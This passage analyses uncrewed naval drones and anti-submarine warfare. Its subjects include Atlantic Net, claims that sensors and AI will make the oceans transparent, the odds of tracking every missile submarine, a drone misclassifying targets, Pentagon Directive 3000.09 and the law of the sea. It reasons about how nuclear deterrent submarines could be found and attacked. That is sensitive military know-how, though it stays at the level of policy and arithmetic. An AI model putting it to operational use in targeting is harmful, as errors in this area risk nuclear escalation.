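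By 2018 the navy was considering different jobs for Sea Hunter, including relaying communications, according to The War Zone's *Navy’s Sea Hunter Drone Ship Is Getting A New Owner* (2018). Its sister ship, Seahawk, is now deployed with the Theodore Roosevelt carrier group. Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026) reports that Seahawk can switch to another communications path if its main link fails and can steer around areas that people have marked off-limits. In September 2026 the navy ordered 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels at around $40 million each, according to Ceder's *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026). Sea Hunter's main legacy so far is therefore a general-purpose fleet of naval drones.

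### Britain's Atlantic Bastion

Britain's Atlantic Bastion plan is meant to combine crewed ships, uncrewed vessels and listening devices across the North Atlantic, rather than rely on a single vessel to follow a submarine continuously. One of its purposes is to protect Britain's own missile submarines, but it is not a bastion in the Russian sense.

In November 2026 the government announced a £90 million framework with the company Ocean Infinity for the first phase, Atlantic Net. The UK Ministry of Defence's *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables* (2026) gives the targets as "Russian submarines" and threats to undersea cables. The network will give warships and attack submarines earlier warning. Allison (2026) reports in *UK Atlantic Net sub-hunting network to go live within months* that the head of the Royal Navy said it would be operational "within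 months". Type 93 uncrewed submarines would join in a later phase.

Companies demonstrated equipment for Atlantic Net over four months from January 2026, including seabed listening systems, boats towing sonar, underwater drones, and aircraft dropping sonobuoys, according to Barton (2026) in *UK testing industry platforms as part of Hybrid Navy*. The navy called the demonstrations successful, but the published account gives no detection ranges or false-alarm rates. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the network would detect a modern Russian submarine or mainly fishing boats.

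The ministry's description doesn't distinguish attack submarines from missile submarines. Russia's missile submarines patrol the North Atlantic as well as the Arctic, according to FPRI's *Atlantic Bastion* (2025), so the network could detect one even if Britain wasn't looking for it. Listening devices between Iceland and Britain are mostly defensive, since they detect submarines heading south towards shipping and cables. But the network's vehicles would threaten Russia's second strike if Britain sent them to the Barents Sea, and Russia could not be sure that Britain never would.

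### Will the ocean become transparent?

Stupples makes an ambitious case that by the 2030s the oceans may become as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. In his scenario, radar satellites would look for disturbances on the sea surface, magnetic sensors would detect steel hulls, and ordinary internet cables would serve as underwater microphones. Hundreds of drones would follow up, and AI would combine all the data.

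*Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), a more formal study from the Australian National University's School of Cybernetics, looked 30 years ahead and concluded that the advantages of missile submarines were "likely to evaporate". Chinese researchers have claimed that an AI system could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 per cent, the South China Morning Post reports. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute replied that this would require several layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on the target's signature, according to Asia Times.

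The strongest part of the case is the benefit of combining sensors. Suppose three kinds of sensor each give a false alarm in 1 per cent of searches, and their errors are independent. All three will give a false alarm in the same search only once in a million searches. But if each detects a real submarine half the time, all three will detect it together only 12.5 per cent of the time. A decoy that imitates a submarine's sound and magnetism would also fool several sensors at once, so their errors wouldn't be independent.

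In the most recent academic study, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), Sanchez argues the opposite. He examines AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection. He calls that improvement evolutionary and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick reaches a similar conclusion for the next 20 years.

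Better magnetic sensors may not make submarines much easier to detect. Stefanick puts the usual detection range at about 1 kilometre, though some claim 6 kilometres for new quantum sensors. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting it at 30 kilometres instead of 1 means picking up a signal 27,000 times weaker. A sensor that sensitive would also register natural magnetic variations and cheap decoys.

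Sound travels farther, but not reliably. Stefanick cites a Chinese study that estimated how far away American sonar could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, between the East China Sea and the Pacific. For a slow submarine, the detection range was 1 to 6 kilometres with an array towed by a ship, and 5 to 63 kilometres with a very large array on the seabed. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is shortening detection ranges in most of the areas it studied.

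If a cheap sensor can detect a slow submarine at 6 kilometres, which is a generous assumption, it covers about 113 square kilometres. Covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take around 88,000 sensors. At $10,000 each, they would cost less than $900 million, so the purchase price is not the main obstacle. But if each sensor gave one false alarm every 100 days, the network would produce about 880 a day, and the navy would have to send aircraft or ships to investigate them. It would also have to communicate with the sensors and replace them.

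Even a good detection may give only a rough position. At its peak, SOSUS, the American network of seabed listening arrays, could locate a submarine only to within a radius of about 97 kilometres, according to Finabel (2026). That is an area about the size of Belgium, so patrol aircraft had to finish the search. They could do that over the open Atlantic, but Russian or Chinese air defences would make such a search very dangerous over a bastion.

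A strait is much easier to watch. A line of 21 sensors, each with a 6-kilometre range, would cross the 250-kilometre Miyako Strait. China is developing a network that runs from seabed sensors to satellites and uses AI to combine the data. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that poor undersea communication made it unlikely that AI would make the sea transparent. He was more worried about narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait.

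New technology also helps the submarines' defenders, who can place sensors close to home and send aircraft to investigate. Suppose an intruder would take 30 days on average to find a missile submarine in a bastion, and the defenders' sensors would take 10 days on average to find the intruder. If both searches are random, the defenders will find the intruder before it finds the submarine 75 per cent of the time. Russia has also advertised Surrogat, an underwater drone that can imitate a submarine to mislead hunters.

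The evidence therefore suggests that submarines will still be able to hide in the open ocean but will become easier to detect in some straits. The Australian forecast looks further ahead than Stefanick's, so both could be right. AI is improving quickly enough that any forecast covering decades deserves caution, although better software can't recover a sound that never reached the sensor.

### Finding every submarine at once

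To disarm an enemy, an attacker has to locate every missile submarine at sea at the same moment. If it has a 90 per cent chance of locating each submarine, independently of the others, its chance of locating all *N* is 0.9ᴺ, which is 66 per cent for four submarines and 35 per cent for ten. To have a 95 per cent chance of locating all ten, the attacker would need a 99.5 per cent chance of locating each one.

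Tracking failures are rarely independent. A storm or a jammed satellite may cause an attacker to lose several submarines together, while a stolen patrol schedule could expose the whole fleet. Suppose the network tracks each submarine with probability 0.99 on 80 per cent of days, when it works well, and 0.54 on the other 20 per cent. The average is still 0.9, but the chance of tracking all ten submarines at once is roughly double what it would be if failures were independent.

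| Submarines at sea | All held, if independent | All held, with good and bad days | All held and destroyed, if independent and each attack works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 4 | 66% | 79% | 43% |
| 10 | 35% | 72% | 12% |

So the simple formula may make submarines look safer than they are. Shared failures also make a bad day much worse for the attacker, who would then miss between four and five of the ten submarines on average. A shortage of trackers can have the opposite effect of shared conditions, because moving a vehicle from one submarine to search for another makes the attacker more likely to find the second but also more likely to lose the first.

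Small fleets are more vulnerable. Britain has four missile submarines but often only one on patrol, so an attacker might need to find just one at sea and strike the rest in port. But if even one submarine survived, it could destroy many cities.

These odds are less reassuring about inadvertent escalation. A deliberate disarming attack requires nearly perfect tracking, but the escalation Posen describes could begin with the loss of a single submarine. The government that lost it wouldn't know whether the attacker was tracking the others, and might fear a disarming attack even if one were impossible.

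### The tracker's dilemma

A submerged vehicle that follows a missile submarine has to stay close without being heard. Passive sonar usually gives only the direction of a sound, so the tracker must manoeuvre to estimate the distance. Stefanick argues that a single tracker needs to be faster and more agile than its target to follow it for long, and that underwater drones lack the endurance.

The imaginary vehicle with a 1,000-kilowatt-hour battery would last 13 days at 5 knots. An American missile submarine typically patrols for about 11 weeks, so following it at that speed would take six vehicles in succession, with handovers between them. Larger vehicles may weaken this objection. Horowitz lists a claimed range of 18,500 kilometres for China's biggest designs. If the claim is accurate, they could travel at 5 knots for 83 days, enough for a whole patrol. Larger vehicles are also easier to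 hear, but the limited endurance of uncrewed vehicles may not protect submarines for as long as Stefanick expected.

Communication is harder to fix. If the tracker never reports, a distant commander doesn't know whether it has found anything. If it reports every six hours, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be up to 30 nautical miles from its last reported position by the next report, within an area of about 9,700 square kilometres. A position that old is useful for directing an aircraft but far too imprecise for aiming a torpedo.

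Reporting exposes the tracker and may also make it lose the target. During a ten-minute transmission, a submarine at 5 knots moves 1.5 kilometres, which could take it out of range if the tracker's sonar reaches only 1 kilometre. To coordinate an attack on ten submarines, ten trackers would have to report at nearly the same time. If the enemy noticed several of these transmissions, it would have good reason to think an attack was about to begin.

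A commander could do without the reports and use VLF radio to broadcast an order to fire, but wouldn't know which trackers still had their targets. If ten trackers each hold their target 90 per cent of the time, at least one will probably have lost its submarine when the order arrives.

The remaining option is to let the tracker decide when to attack. This removes the need for a communications link but creates the worst risk, since one vehicle with a faulty classifier or an outdated permission could sink part of another state's nuclear deterrent. For a government that doesn't intend to start a nuclear war, almost no military gain would justify giving a vehicle this authority.

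### Mistaking a missile submarine for an attack submarine

An uncrewed vehicle could attack a ballistic-missile submarine even if its navy had not authorized such attacks. In a conventional war, the navy might allow the vehicle to attack enemy attack submarines, and the vehicle could mistake a missile submarine for one.

Missile submarines are larger than attack submarines. The biggest are close to 170 metres long, while China's Shang-class attack submarines are about 110 metres, but passive sonar doesn't measure length. Both types have reactors, pumps and propellers, and Russia's newest missile submarines are thought to be only slightly noisier than its newest attack submarines. Shallow water also filters out some of the frequencies that help distinguish vessels. Active sonar could estimate size better, but its pulses would reveal the uncrewed vehicle.

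Suppose each of four attack submarines and two missile submarines is equally likely to pass an uncrewed vehicle. The vehicle's classifier correctly identifies 90 per cent of attack submarines and mistakes 5 per cent of missile submarines for attack submarines. When it reports an attack submarine, there is a 2.7 per cent chance that the target carries nuclear missiles. If the vehicle attacked 20 targets reported as attack submarines in waters with the same mix, the chance of hitting at least one missile submarine would be about 42 per cent.

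Programmers could tell the vehicle to hold its fire whenever a contact might be a missile submarine. An enemy could exploit this by having its attack submarines play recordings of missile submarines. In most wars the rule would still be worthwhile, because letting an attack submarine escape is a much smaller mistake than sinking a missile submarine.

Vessels can collide underwater even when neither is hunting the other. In February 2009, the British missile submarine HMS Vanguard and its French counterpart Le Triomphant collided in the Atlantic. Both crews survived, and the countries were allies. If an uncrewed vehicle struck a Russian missile submarine during a crisis, the submarine's captain would have no obvious way to tell an accident from a failed attack.

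### Restraints and how to check them

Analysts have proposed limiting anti-submarine operations against ballistic-missile submarines. Stefanick quotes the political scientist David Logan, who suggests that the United States may have to give up some conventional advantage to reduce the risk of Chinese nuclear use. No nuclear powers are publicly known to have agreed on limits for uncrewed vehicles near these submarines, which leaves open what such limits could look like and whether a rival could check them.

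**Exclusion areas** would keep armed uncrewed vehicles out of agreed parts of the bastions. The main objection is that enemy attack submarines could shelter there too. A narrower rule could still let crewed submarines enter, preserving most of the ability to attack there while keeping a human commander in charge of any attack. Software such as Seahawk's can already steer a vessel around forbidden areas, but a submerged vehicle would need a wide margin because its estimate of its position drifts.

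The state whose submarines the area protects could check compliance with its own sensors. If the sensors had a 30 per cent chance of detecting each intruder, and detections were independent, they would have a 97 per cent chance of detecting at least one of ten. Verification would therefore work much better against the large campaign needed for a disarming attack than against a single vehicle that might fire a torpedo by mistake.

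**Unarmed trackers** would remove that danger, at least from the vehicles themselves, and could still be useful in a conventional war. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that anti-submarine warfare can succeed without damaging or destroying submarines, according to Shephard Media's *Subsea surveillance* (2026). For instance, a tracker might force a submarine to leave an area by revealing its position.

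An unarmed tracker can still guide somebody else's weapon, so its target may see it as preparation for an attack. Checking that it is unarmed would require inspections in port, where each navy would want to hide its sonar and software. Inspectors could look for torpedo tubes and external mounts such as the one on Excalibur, but they couldn't rule out a weapon that the navy added after they left, or explosives inside a vehicle designed to destroy itself.

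**Notification** would be easier to start with. Since 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have had an agreement to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead. Governments can check these notices by satellite because missile launches are visible from space. They are unlikely to announce the routes of hidden underwater vehicles, but they could agree to report a collision or a vehicle failure near a bastion, and to say whether the vehicle was armed.

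The other government could compare such a report with its own sonar recordings or search for the wreck. A buoy from the failed vehicle could also transmit an identification code that the two governments had agreed on in advance. The code would prove who owned the vehicle, but not that its purpose was innocent. The owner would have to admit that it had sent a vehicle close to another state's nuclear deterrent, so it might stay silent if it thought nobody had noticed.

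## The Pentagon's rule on lost communications and the law on uncrewed vessels

Without agreed limits, what an armed uncrewed submarine may do near another state's missile submarines depends mostly on its owner's rules. The United States has published the most detailed rules. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version and dropped its clause on weapons that lose contact with their operators.

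The directive may soon change again. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update, including shorter testing and less room for commanders to use their judgement. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 directive is the latest known version.

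### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if a person can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find and track potential targets, time the firing and provide terminal guidance, as long as a person decides which targets to attack.

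The 2023 text also defines a "specific target group". The term covers a particular flotilla of enemy vessels but not a class of target, such as one model of tank. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, calls this the most significant clarification in the directive.

Most autonomous weapons need senior review. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development, and three officials must approve it again before the military fields it. Among other things, they check that the weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, that its design accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target, and that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

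The directive does not define "appropriate", as Human Rights Watch (2023) complains. It is hard to tell how demanding the review is. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, and in 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need. Scharre notes that a single reviewing official can now request the waiver, whereas the 2012 wording suggested that they all had to agree.

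The directive doesn't cover some systems, including mines. The torpedo inside a Hammerhead capsule can therefore wait for months and attack a submarine without any senior review under this policy. The review would apply if an uncrewed submarine carried the same torpedo under the same orders. The directive doesn't define a mine, so lawyers could argue about whether a vehicle counts as one if it settles on the seabed, switches off its motor and waits for a target.

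The directive also does not apply to unarmed vehicles, even one built to follow missile submarines. It excludes torpedoes that an operator guides by wire, but it defines an operator as a person, so a torpedo wired to a vehicle's computer would not qualify for that exclusion.

### The clause that disappeared

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapons could attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected.

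Under this rule, a vehicle that lost contact could still attack a target someone had chosen earlier. Senior officials could also use the review to approve weapons that did not meet the rule.

The Pentagon seems not to have explained publicly why it dropped the clause, and Scharre doesn't mention the change in his notes on the most important revisions. The clause may have become redundant. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon avoids the review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work as an autonomous weapon. Software that starts choosing targets when the link fails would give the weapon such a mode, so it would need the review anyway.

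Dropping the clause matters more for accidents. The old clause specified what a design had to prevent, but the new exemption depends on the weapon's intended behaviour, which doesn't include faults. The 2023 directive covers faults through a general duty to minimise failures. It lists degraded communications as one cause of failure, but defines minimising as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". This approach is poorly suited to an uncrewed submarine, which is out of contact for most of a normal patrol.

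### One vehicle under three orders

Suppose the uncrewed submarine in the strait is American and carries torpedoes. It leaves port under one of three orders and spends most of its 20 days out of contact.

| Order | Type of weapon | Senior review | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack this named ship | Semi-autonomous | No, if the system has no autonomous mode | Whether finding the ship again counts as selecting it |
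| Attack any submarine of this class in this area | Autonomous | Yes | Whether the commander's intentions count at departure or at the attack |
| Defend yourself | Autonomous | Yes, if it uses lethal force and nobody can intervene | How much "defending" covers |

A vehicle **ordered to attack a named ship** needs no senior review, even if it fires two weeks later, because a person has selected the target. But the vehicle first has to find the ship. The directive defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target" or group for engagement, yet it also lets semi-autonomous weapons identify potential targets. This overlap hardly matters for a torpedo that a crew fires at a ship it is tracking, because ten minutes after the crew's last fix, a ship making 15 knots is still within an area of about 20 square nautical miles. After a day in open water, that area could be about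 400,000 square nautical miles.

For weapons that lock on after launch, the directive relies on tactics that make it likely the seeker will find only the chosen target. No tactic can do that over such an area. If the vehicle has to pick the ship out of hundreds by its sound, a reviewer could reasonably conclude that the vehicle is selecting the target.

If the same software could also carry out the second order, the exemption would not apply and the whole system would need the review. An update that added this ability later would also require a review, because the directive covers modifications that turn a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

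**Attack any submarine of this class in this area.** This order clearly needs the review, because a class of submarine isn't a specific target group. But an officer might be able to reword it. If intelligence reports that three submarines of the class left port on Tuesday, an order to attack "the three submarines that left on Tuesday" describes something much like a flotilla. Under either order, the vehicle would listen for the same sounds and attack the same boats, and it probably couldn't tell if a fourth boat of the class had joined them.

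Scharre reads the limits on time and area to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". But the directive sets no maximum for either, so six months in the Pacific would count as a limit, just as ten days in a strait would.

It also doesn't specify whether the weapon must follow the commander's intentions at departure or those at the moment of attack. In the example, the two differ because of the ceasefire on day 14. A weapon that can't keep to the commander's intentions must break off the attack or obtain further instructions, but nothing would prompt a vehicle to do either if it hasn't received news of the ceasefire.

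In 2012 the exemption for defensive weapons covered only the defence of crewed platforms and installations. The 2023 version added operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people. Scharre points out that this addition, unlike the exemption for crewed platforms, isn't limited to intercepting sudden or overwhelming attacks. Its wording might therefore cover firing at the submarine that launched a torpedo as well as at the torpedo. The submarine presumably counts as materiel, even though it has people inside.

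But a weapon is operator-supervised only if its design lets a person step in before it does unacceptable damage. Nobody can step in when a submerged vehicle has no link, so this order needs the review too. Another paragraph of the directive forbids commanders to use weapons outside the exempted conditions without specific approval. This largely answers a manufacturer who might argue that the vehicle's design allows supervision because it has a mast.

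The vehicle could also defend itself without firing a torpedo. Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment is exempt, which would probably cover a device that uses noise to confuse an incoming torpedo. A navy willing to lose some vehicles could limit them to such defenses.

### Can a vessel without a crew be a warship?

Foreign governments will judge the vehicle by international law, much of which was written for vessels with people on board. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries the external marks of its nationality, has a commissioned officer in command, and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The United States has not joined the convention but accepts its navigation rules as customary law.

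On a strict reading of the legal definition, a vessel with nobody aboard can't be a warship. A looser reading is based on the definition's purpose. The definition goes back to a 1907 treaty on converting merchant ships into warships. Governments wanted to prevent a return to privateering, in which private ships fought for profit, so they required the commander to be answerable to the state. An officer ashore can serve that purpose. The US Navy's 2022 legal handbook follows the looser reading and accepts remote command and crewing.

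The looser reading works well for a naval drone whose crew steers it by satellite. It is weaker for a submerged vehicle that its commander can't reach for a week, because "command" then means little more than having written the orders. A crewed submarine can be out of contact for just as long, but its commander is on board.

Warship status matters because states have traditionally allowed only warships to attack and capture ships at sea. A torpedo doesn't need that status when a warship fires it, and a navy could likewise call its uncrewed submarine a weapon of the ship that launched it. That argument is less convincing for a vehicle that leaves from a pier, fires its own weapons and returns to rearm. No international court is known to have settled the question.

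### Immunity and capture

A vehicle may have immunity even if it isn't a warship. On the high seas, the 1982 convention also protects ships that a state uses only for non-commercial government service. The convention doesn't define "ship", so a government could argue that a small drone is merely equipment. The United States called the glider that China took in 2016 a "sovereign immune vessel", while China called it an unidentified device. Clear markings and an identification signal would make it harder to call a vehicle unidentified, but a navy is unlikely to want either on a vehicle it is trying to hide.

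This immunity doesn't protect a vessel from an enemy in wartime. A state at war may capture its opponent's military equipment and keep it. If Iran did seize American drones during the war in September 2026, the captures themselves were probably lawful, unlike China's seizure of the glider in peacetime.

In another country's territorial waters, which extend up to 12 nautical miles from shore, underwater vehicles exercising the right of innocent passage must travel on the surface and show their flag. The coastal state may require a foreign warship to leave immediately if it ignores the state's rules and a request to comply, but a submerged vehicle may be unable to receive such a request.

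In October 1981 a Soviet submarine ran aground near the Swedish naval base at Karlskrona. Sweden questioned the captain and released the boat after about ten days. If a damaged uncrewed submarine ran aground there today, Sweden would have nobody aboard to question. Sweden might want to open the vehicle to check for live weapons, and the owner could call that a violation of the vehicle's immunity.

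### Precautions and survivors

The San Remo Manual on naval warfare requires people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to take all feasible measures to confine it to military objectives. They must also cancel or suspend it once it becomes clear that civilian losses would be excessive. When an uncrewed submarine will be out of contact, officers have to do most of this before it departs, by deciding what evidence is sufficient to fire and what should stop an attack.

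Much depends on what is "feasible". An uncrewed submarine can raise a mast to check a target without endangering a crew, so its owner has a weaker excuse for not looking than the captain of a crewed one. In the busy strait imagined earlier, where a sonar match had only a 16 per cent chance of being right, firing on a match without first raising a camera would be very hard to defend.

A navy also may not attack a ship that has clearly surrendered, but a vehicle relying on sonar could miss a lowered flag or a white flag. It might hear the ship's engines stop, but the ship could also have broken down or be listening for submarines.

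The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the parties to a conflict to take "all possible measures" after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. Crewed submarines have little room for survivors and put themselves in danger by staying. In September 1942 the German submarine U-156 sank the British liner Laconia, began rescuing survivors and broadcast its position. An American aircraft attacked the submarine anyway, and Admiral Dönitz then ordered his submarines to stop such rescues.

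An uncrewed submarine can't take survivors aboard, but the duty falls on the state, which can send a ship or tell others where to look if it knows about the sinking. If the vehicle waits three days for its next planned report, people in cold water will have died before rescuers set out. A buoy released as the vehicle fires could transmit the position within minutes. A state that chose to leave out such a cheap device would struggle to argue that it had taken all possible measures.

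Merchant ships have stronger protection. A 1936 protocol prohibits a submarine from sinking one without first putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists. An uncrewed submarine could hardly comply, so a general order to sink merchant ships would be unlawful except against those that had become military objectives, for example by carrying troops.

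Judging by the wartime record, that protocol may do little to restrain navies. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Dönitz had breached the law of submarine warfare but did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the US Navy had also waged unrestricted submarine warfare.

### The United Nations talks

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. By early 2023, more than 70 countries thought a new binding treaty was necessary, according to Human Rights Watch. The United States opposed one and had proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and organisations want regulation or a ban. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block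 an agreement.

In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. In late 2025 more than 150 states voted in the General Assembly for a resolution urging the group to finish, while the United States and Russia voted against it. The group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. Any treaty would still have to be negotiated and ratified after the conference, so at the end of 2026 no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons bound any navy.

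The experts' 2023 report listed possible limits on the types of target and on an operation's duration, geographical scope and scale. Later drafts from the group's chair kept similar limits but set no figures. The class order in the strait could formally satisfy them, since it specifies one type of submarine, one area and a period of ten days. A treaty would restrict the vehicle much more if it limited how long the vehicle could keep attacking after its last confirmed order. With a limit of 48 hours, for instance, the navy could renew the permission through daily low-frequency broadcasts, but the vehicle would have to stop attacking two days after the last one.

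The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed stricter rules in 2021. Besides limits on targets, duration and area, it wants people to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene in time and switch them off. A vehicle out of contact for weeks couldn't meet that requirement. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control". Such a ban would probably rule out the class order too, though a navy could claim that its officers exercised control when they set the limits.

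Limits on target type might restrict the vehicle least. The Red Cross wants autonomous weapons confined to objects that are military by nature and to places without civilians. Enemy submarines are military by nature, and few civilians travel under water. A treaty based on these two limits could therefore permit attacks on submarines more readily than on ships in a crowded strait. Unless negotiators added an exception for ballistic-missile submarines, the treaty would do little to protect them.
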